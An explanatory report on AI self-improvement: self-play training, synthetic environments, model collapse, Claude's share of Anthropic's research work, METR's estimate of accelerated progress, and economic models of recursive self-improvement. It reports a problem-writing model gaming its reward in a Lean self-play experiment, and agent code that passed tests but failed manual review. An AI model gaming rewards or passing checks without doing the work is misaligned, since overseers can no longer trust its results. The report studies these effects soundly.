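A model that judges an agent's attempts gives a much better training signal when it also sees the results of code checks. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to use tools in simulated applications, and compared three ways of scoring its attempts. The agent's score on a separate test of tool use was 53.8 before training. It rose to 55.5 when GPT-5 judged the transcripts alone, 60.0 when code checked the application's database, and 65.9 when GPT-5 judged the transcripts together with the results of the code checks. Code alone sometimes gave the wrong score when the application malfunctioned, and GPT-5 could recognise such cases from the transcript.

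### Self-play

A model can write the problems it trains on if something else can check the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a single model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The solver must then predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python checks the answer in each case.

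The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate s:

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 otherwise

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, and zero if the solver succeeds in all or none of them.

Models specialised in code gained 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model also gained 15.2 points in mathematics, although its self-play used only code puzzles. "Zero" refers only to the number of outside training problems, since the models had already learned from a large pretraining corpus. Self-play may have mostly taught them to use that knowledge better.

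R-Zero, also from 2025, gets its answer key from the solver instead of from Python. According to *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), the solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the key. The question writer gets the highest reward when exactly half of the attempts match that answer.

### Synthetic environments

To produce training data for agents, a model has to write the environment as well as the task. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 invent 1,000 applications, such as shops and travel services, and write the database, tools, tasks and code for checking the results for each. This cost about 57 cents per environment, compared with around $20,000 for a handmade imitation of a shopping site. But the generated environments have no visual interface, so they can't replace such a site for training an agent that works from screenshots.

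Many of the environments also have bugs. In a sample of 100, GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found them in 83%, though these blocked only 14% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively. Training on 10 environments made a 4-billion-parameter agent worse, but training on 100 improved it, and training on 526 improved it further. Training helped mostly on easy tasks. On the tool-use test, the 8-billion-parameter agent gained 26.7 points on the tasks that needed the fewest tool calls and 1.1 points on those that needed the most.

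Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* that an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks on 500 newly generated websites, because of broken links, missing buttons and contradictory data. After automatic checks and repairs, it could complete 94.8%.

A model can write tasks that are hard for it to solve as long as the answers are easy to check. In one example from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, an agent plans a three-day trip under rules about prices and ratings. The plan requires 12 choices of hotels, restaurants and attractions. With ten options for each choice, there are a trillion possible plans, but checking one takes only a few comparisons. DeepSeek's agent wrote each task with a solution and a checker, then made the task harder in steps. DeepSeek kept only the environments whose tasks the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

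### Self-improvement and distillation

Wang and colleagues' agents learned from their own attempts, but a stronger model had built and graded their exercises, so their gains don't show what they could have achieved alone. Distillation relies on a stronger model more directly, since the weaker model trains on its outputs or learns to match its token probabilities. Distillation is a good way to improve a small model, but it can't explain how the best model improves, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, there is no stronger model to distill from.

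A model can act as its own teacher if it is given extra information. In self-distillation, one copy of the model is given the correct solution to a problem, and a second copy, without the solution, is trained to match the first's token probabilities. Chen and colleagues report that the second copy may mainly learn the first's style, because a model given the solution writes shorter and more direct text.

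### Where the new information comes from

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from text it wrote itself. Without a check, it can't on average. Training on an answer y changes the parameters in the direction ∇log p(y), which makes y more likely. If the model draws its answers from its own distribution p and trains on all of them, the average change is

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

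where the sum runs over all possible answers, whose probabilities always add up to 1. Individual updates still move the model, but only at random.

A verifier breaks this balance. If it accepts a fraction a of the model's answers, the KL divergence of the accepted answers from the model's own distribution is log₂(1/a) bits. This is 6 bits if the verifier accepts one answer in 64, 1 bit if it accepts half, and 0 if it accepts them all. The most informative problems are therefore those the model rarely solves, but the model needs many attempts at them to produce an accepted answer.

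Searching over many attempts can help even without a verifier, which is why R-Zero works. Suppose a model's single attempts are right 50% of the time, but its most common answer is right on 70% of questions. Training on the most common answers can raise the accuracy of single attempts to about 70%. After that, the attempts mostly agree, so the model can learn little more from them, and its remaining wrong answers have become harder to correct.

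Models can also get facts they lack from outside sources. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions they write themselves, using an external search tool, and *Agent-World* (2026) fills its environments with data from the web. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the model that writes the questions a few examples from humans.

Chen and colleagues had models from three providers criticise and revise their own answers for ten rounds without any of these sources. The amount of change in their content fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round made the content change more again. This experiment involved no training, but the same lack of new information limits a training loop.

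### Model collapse

When each model learns only from the previous one, information lost by chance cannot be recovered. If a fact appears in 1% of a model's texts and its successor trains on 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none contains the fact. Neither the successor nor any later model can then learn it. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models in such a chain lost the rare parts of the original data and degenerated, an effect known as model collapse.

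Other researchers replied that developers don't normally throw away their old data. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two procedures, replacing the data in each generation and adding new data to the old. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises this and later work as showing that the two procedures can behave very differently and that keeping the real data can prevent collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple statistical model. With full replacement, the minimum error at first grows with the square of the number of generations, but even 1% real data changes the overall behaviour.

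Accumulation does not guarantee that a model avoids collapse, because the proofs that it does depend on technical conditions that a real training run may not meet. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on keeping the proportion of real data high enough, and accumulation lowers that proportion. If every generation adds as much synthetic text as there was real text at the start, the real share falls to 10% after nine generations.

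Later work has shifted its focus from the quantity of synthetic data to its selection. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which verified synthetic data did much better than unverified data, and sometimes better than the full human-written set. Biased selection, however, can speed up collapse. Developers can avoid the collapse reported in 2024 by keeping real data and checking what they add, but according to Chen and colleagues, nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

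### Gains over successive rounds

Self-play can lose variety in a similar way, because the model that writes the questions may keep producing the kinds that earned rewards before. Li and colleagues trained two models for five rounds with R-Zero and with their own method, R-Diverse, which penalises questions that need the same solution procedure as earlier ones. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests.

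| Model and method | Before training | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

With R-Zero, the smaller model lost nearly everything it had gained, and the share of questions repeating earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, as judged by GPT-4o. R-Diverse kept improving both models, but more slowly over time. The smaller one gained 2.7 points a round over the first three rounds and about 1 point a round over the next two. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also finds that the variety of questions stops growing early, and that restoring it raises an 8-billion-parameter solver's score by 4.4 points.

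Some loops improve for longer. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a vision-language model of the same size improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment, with 200 rounds on 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. For each theorem the solver hadn't proved, a second copy of the model wrote an easier, related problem. A third copy, the guide, scored the new problem for relevance and clarity. The problem writer's reward was this score multiplied by the solver's failure rate, or zero if the problem was impossible or among the easiest 30%.

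Without the guide, the problem writer learned to game its reward. More than 80% of its problems ended in long lists of alternatives joined by "or", which the solver could sometimes prove but learned little from. Training with the guide passed the estimated ceiling of ordinary RL in fewer than 80 rounds and had an estimated ceiling 7% higher. The guide accounted for only a small part of this gain, since the ceiling was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it. Basing new problems on unsolved theorems mattered more, since self-play without either feature did no better than RL.

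After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. This doesn't make the smaller model the better prover, because it had made roughly 1,900 attempts per theorem, counting those on related problems, and had trained on the same theorems throughout. The comparison with RL is more informative because both methods started with the same model and used the same theorems.

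### Bounded refinement and open-ended loops

Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, from an open-ended loop, which also changes the standard of improvement or the way the system improves. Nearly all the papers they survey are about bounded refinement. Bailey and colleagues' experiment is a clear example, because Lean's rules never change and the guide is not trained during the rounds. Bailey and colleagues expect the guide would also have to learn before the method could solve the hardest problems.

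An open-ended loop is harder to check. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that the value of a new concept, such as entropy, often becomes clear only through later work it made possible. A test written beforehand would miss much of that value. Chen and colleagues add that a loop can be accurate and stable even when the question it addresses is no longer worth answering. Steady gains on theorems or mathematics tests are therefore weak evidence that a model could direct its own improvement.

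### What developers disclose

DeepSeek reports training V3.2 on about 85,000 agent tasks. Models wrote the instructions for 64% of them, but only 5% ran in synthetic environments. The largest group was 50,275 search tasks. Agents explored obscure topics with a real search engine and wrote questions about them, other agents tried to answer, and a further agent checked the results. DeepSeek kept a question only if its reference answer was correct and all the other answers were wrong. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) mentions generating rollouts for distillation as well as for RL.

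In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that AI systems creating or selecting better training data for their successors is "plausibly already happening". They also suggest that data from a model's own interactions may relieve a shortage of good human text. They do not say in either statement how much of this data Google uses.

DeepSeek's figures cover agent tasks, not the share of a pretraining corpus that models wrote. Chen and colleagues note that outsiders know only what the companies choose to publish, and that this limits knowledge of the most advanced systems most of all. To measure the effect of synthetic data, a company would need paired training runs with and without it. It would also need to record which model wrote the data, because a gain from a stronger model's data is distillation rather than self-improvement.

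## AI systems doing AI research

A model can help build its successor by producing training data and by doing parts of the research, such as writing training code, running experiments and working out why an experiment failed. At Anthropic, Claude now writes most of the code and can carry out whole experiments, while people still decide which problems are worth working on. The company's models appear to be improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, but Anthropic has kept most of the evidence private.

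### From a question to the next experiment

Suppose a team wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. Someone has to choose a question, such as whether more worked examples late in pretraining would help, then design an experiment to answer it, write and run the code, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how much of this work Claude does.

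| Step | What Claude does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Helps staff come up with more ideas than they can pursue | Decide which problems matter |
| Design an experiment | Designs its own, given a goal and a way to score the results | Set the goal and the scoring |
| Write the code | Writes over 80% of the code Anthropic adopts | Direct the work and review it |
| Run it | Runs code, fixes failures and passes work to other agents | Lead the most important parts of model training |
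| Interpret the results | Traces failures and odd results to their causes | Decide which results to trust |
| Decide what comes next | Suggests next steps, some better than the researcher's own | Recognise dead ends |

One of Anthropic's examples covers several of the middle steps. A routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found a debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days for a person. The engineer didn't need to suggest a method, but the problem and the test of success were already obvious.

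### Code written by Claude

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The real share may be higher, because Anthropic can't trace every line and the remainder includes code that other software generates automatically.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would make the increase slightly larger, since output was flat until 2024 and then rose. Most of the growth is recent. Thomas Kwa of METR puts output per person at 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

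Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another Claude model judged these sessions, and the mix of tasks changes over time.

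Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, since producing eight times as much code also means having eight times as much to review. It now has Claude check every change first. In a retrospective test, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai, so it can't yet replace careful human review.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

Claude does best when the goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

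If the original code took an hour, Opus 4's version would take 20 minutes and Mythos Preview's just over a minute. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs would not speed up this much. The comparison between models is more informative than the size of any one speed-up because they all started with the same code.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic scored the work by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance (0%) and that of the strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours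 of combined work and about $18,000 of computation.

The agents had many more hours than the two people, who together would have worked about 80 in a normal week. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. More importantly, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A general weakness of searching for whatever raises a fixed score is that the resulting method can do very well on the problem used to develop it and still be of limited use elsewhere.

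AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, was an earlier system of this kind. In each round, it gives a Gemini model a program that has scored well, along with other good attempts, and asks for changes. An evaluator runs and scores the new program, and AlphaEvolve adds it to the collection from which it picks the next program to change. One result was a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training. It made this operation 23% faster, which saves about 19% of the operation's time, but shortened the whole training run by only 1%. The operation must therefore have taken about 5% of the run.

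### Agents that improve their own harness

An agent can use the same kind of search to improve its own harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, kept an archive of coding agents that all used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round:

1. The system picked an agent from the archive, usually one with a good score.
2. The agent examined the record of a task it had failed and proposed an improvement to its own code, such as a better tool for editing files.
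3. It made the change, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted a set of programming tasks and joined the archive if it still worked.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first, with no change to the model's weights. Anthropic had already reported 49% for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, using a simple human-written harness, so the search seems to have mostly made up for a weak starting point. This fits METR's later finding that the choice among several good harnesses makes little difference.

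The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent was scored on tasks that had helped to select it, and picking the best of many versions favours lucky ones. If 80 versions of an agent can each solve exactly half of all tasks, and each attempts 100, the luckiest will score about 62%. Researchers can avoid this error by testing the winner on tasks that were not used in the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements did carry over to other models and to a second benchmark, so they were not just luck.

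A better harness could in principle make the agent better at improving its harness, which would be a form of recursive self-improvement. With a fixed model, though, the agent will probably run out of useful changes, because the harness can't supply knowledge or judgement that the model lacks. To go further, the agent would have to help train a better model, which takes much more compute.

### Choosing the next step

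When researchers have no fixed score to aim for, they depend on judgement about what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement using real sessions from January to March 2026, in which researchers used Claude Code on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic selected 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, gave various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

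Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of more than eight points, so the 13-point improvement is probably real, but its true size could be much smaller or larger.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always followed the model would therefore avoid some detours but give up many good ideas. The remaining problem is knowing in advance whether the researcher's own next move is strong or weak.

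Anthropic argues that AI can greatly speed up research even if its judgement never becomes very good. Major new ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, find out what breaks and fix it. If Claude does this work, each researcher can direct more of it. The argument is convincing if people have time to direct the extra work well, but Anthropic's staff already have more ideas and code than they can evaluate, so the steps that still need people may increasingly limit the pace of research.

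### Why self-reports run high

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Its surveys for two earlier models had fewer than 20 respondents, and METR (2026) found that the survey results in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. One problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

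A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives the clearest reason to doubt such estimates. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR also had an agent attempt some of the tasks alone. Its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

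This result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but people may still misjudge their own speed. Measuring AI's usefulness by withholding it gets harder as AI becomes more useful. When METR tried to update the trial with a second study, some developers avoided submitting tasks they expected AI to help with most, because they might have had to do them without it. METR (2026) concluded that its estimate of how much AI helps was probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI.

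METR therefore also relies on surveys, and has tried to improve the questions. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become (value). The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the question's wording.

The two measures differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of three days. But if the chart is barely useful, the researcher would never have spent three days on it, and the project has gained little. In a more useful example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were worthwhile, but they should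 not be counted as four years of research, because nobody would have assigned four years of work to them.

Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could find public results from only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic, or may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be representative.

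### From lines of code to research

Kwa estimated researcher uplift, meaning how many times as much research a person gets done with AI, from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that research output is

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With β = 0.5 and no speed-up in other work, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much research.

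The answer would be different if research required code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then save researchers only the half of their time that they used to spend on it, so their output could at most double, and they would have no use for more than twice as much code. The eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that the proportions are not fixed, provided the additional code is as useful as the old code.

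Kwa also tried less extreme assumptions. If extra code is hard to use without more of the other work, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding has become about 23 times as fast, researchers spend only 17% of their time on it, and their total output is 2.75 times as high. If code can easily replace other work, coding has become only about four times as fast, researchers spend 95% of their time on it, and their total output is 3.07 times as high. The estimate hardly changes because when coding speeds up more, each extra line is worth less.

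The uplift estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same purpose, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold after adjusting for length. If AI also speeds up important code less, estimated uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write code because it has become easy or fun, even when it contributes little. Kwa still thinks uplift is probably above 2 and gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

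Experiments need compute as well as labour, so a company whose researchers get 2.8 times as much done becomes less than 2.8 times as fast. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research and development is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 in labour makes research and development 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of its progress, although its staff reported a fourfold gain.

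### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment directly estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving, so it relies less on lines of code or staff self-assessments. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the data included scores for unreleased models, but that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

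Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain about the figure and wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores rose about 29 points a year after October 2025, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). METR found that this was 1.9 times the earlier rate, which implies that scores had been rising about 15 points a year.

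METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The ratio also depends on assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone doesn't rule out a very small acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may have adapted its models less to benchmarks than other developers did. The figures for Anthropic alone would be misleading if the first explanation is right, but they might be the better guide if the second is.

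The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. The larger Claude Mythos models might have produced a single jump in scores, without any lasting change in the rate of progress. Scores for unreleased models make this less likely, because they continue along the steeper line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay shows that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well, which would mean a smaller lasting acceleration.

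METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions simply add together, Anthropic would now be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of twice the old rate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

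Reinforcement learning (RL) may be another factor. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found that growth in the leading ECI score accelerated by 90% that year. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Large-scale RL may therefore have caused a single acceleration at each company, but later at Anthropic. Coding agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so they don't necessarily explain Anthropic's.

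RL is a serious alternative explanation for the fast progress in late 2025, and it is compatible with METR's view that AI was not yet the main cause then. It is less clear that RL explains why progress has stayed fast through 2026. METR's evidence might settle the question, but Anthropic removed it from the published report.

The contract let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR say when Anthropic had done so. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, forecasts and other material, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and METR acknowledges that it has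 an interest in keeping its access to AI companies.

Anthropic's statements partly support the estimate. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version. It thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. One indicator in that version implied 1.97. After reading the private version, METR found it plausible that the models of July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated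 progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

So far, AI seems to be speeding up research mainly by helping people. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try many more of them. METR found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs that this might change.

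### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Cotra estimates a speedup of around tenfold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The first of the estimate's three steps is to separate the contribution of training compute from that of better methods. Since effective compute is the product of the two, their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth, one unit a year out of a total of two. For the total to double to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, triple their earlier contribution. If compute used to contribute only a third of the growth, the contribution from methods must have risen 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two- to threefold to allow for the uncertainty.

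The second step accounts for the fact that finding better methods takes compute to test ideas as well as labour. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. The range of two to three therefore becomes four to nine.

The third step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each later one takes more work. After several months of fast progress, researchers need a larger uplift to maintain the pace, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. At that level, a researcher does ten days of work in one day, including all the thinking, reading and coding. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

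In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of about 12 for the average uplift from the best internal model. People voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The agreement between the two figures adds little support, because developers have misjudged their own speed by a wide margin before.

The estimate is also extremely sensitive to METR's starting figure. The table shows the uplift needed after the first two steps, assuming that compute previously contributed half of the growth and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

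| Overall progress, compared with before | Progress in methods | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x |

All of these rates are within the range that METR considers plausible. The answer also changes if AI caused only part of the acceleration. If, without AI, progress would now be 1.2 times as fast as before, methods would be improving 1.4 times as fast as before without AI and three times as fast with it. AI would then have increased the rate by a factor of 3 / 1.4 ≈ 2.1, which would require a labour uplift of about 4.6 instead of 9.

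Kwa's calculation also suggests a lower figure. Applying Cotra's first two steps to an uplift of 2.8 from code would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. That estimate was for the second quarter of 2026, and the increase in code was much smaller in late 2025, at the start of the year that METR measured. A doubling over the whole year would require that AI helped a great deal with work other than coding, that other causes contributed more than METR thinks, or that labour matters more to progress than Cotra assumes.

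## When AI-driven research would accelerate itself

Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast as before, but the company has also been hiring staff, adding computing power and using its own models for far more of the work. The acceleration would be self-sustaining if progress kept speeding up after all of that growth stopped. According to a September 2026 calculation, the feedback from AI to AI research was still too weak for this. The inputs are so uncertain that changing one of them to another plausible value reverses this conclusion.

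### One turn of the loop

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5, and a company needs four times as many researchers to double its discoveries.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop with three links. Research effort, which combines the work of people, AI agents and experiments, makes training more efficient. More efficient training produces a more capable model, and a more capable model adds to research effort. The loop accelerates by itself if

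return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

All three factors are elasticities. The return to research is how much efficiency eventually rises, in percent, when research effort rises by 1%, given that ideas get harder to find.

Suppose a company finds a trick that makes training 10% more efficient. If the product is 0.5, the better model helps researchers find roughly another 5%, then 2.5%, and the total levels off near 20%. If the product is 1.1, each round adds more than the one before.

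### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because training efficiency, research staff and computing power had all grown about threefold a year. They estimate how capability responds to efficiency using Epoch AI's data on models' scores and training compute. Doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same. Their scale treats each ECI point as the same proportional increase in capability, so this is an elasticity of 6.5.

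The remaining factor must exceed 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15, so one extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09, or 9% per point, which makes the whole product about 0.56. Meeting the condition would have required a roughly tenfold uplift over the same 16 points.

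The 9% is the least well-supported number. It rests on a survey that probably overstated the uplift and was about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Research also needs compute for experiments, so a gain in people's productivity raises total research effort by a smaller percentage. These problems suggest 9% is too high, but it is an average, and the most recent points have probably helped research more than the earlier ones.

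Spending can also be used to estimate this factor, because an input's share of spending equals its elasticity if a company divides its budget efficiently. Older research implies that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the model. To meet the condition, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers (0.15 / 0.30). No company publishes this share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started below 1%.

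A higher estimate of the return to research could change the conclusion. The threefold growth in efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, while Epoch AI's essay on software progress gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If research effort still grew threefold, a tenfold gain would make the return ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1. One ECI point would then have to add only 7% to research effort, so the estimated 9% would be enough. But effort may also have grown faster than threefold since coding agents arrived, which would lower the return again.

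### What a doubling of speed shows

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came two months later, adds evidence that AI's contribution is large and growing. It also undermines one of the calibration's methods, which estimates the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort, because that calculation is valid only when progress is steady. But METR did not measure what would happen if staff and compute stopped growing.

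*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a similar model to show that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying feedback. A company can speed up by spending more, without strengthening the feedback loop. A loop that has just passed the threshold may at first look like ordinary progress.

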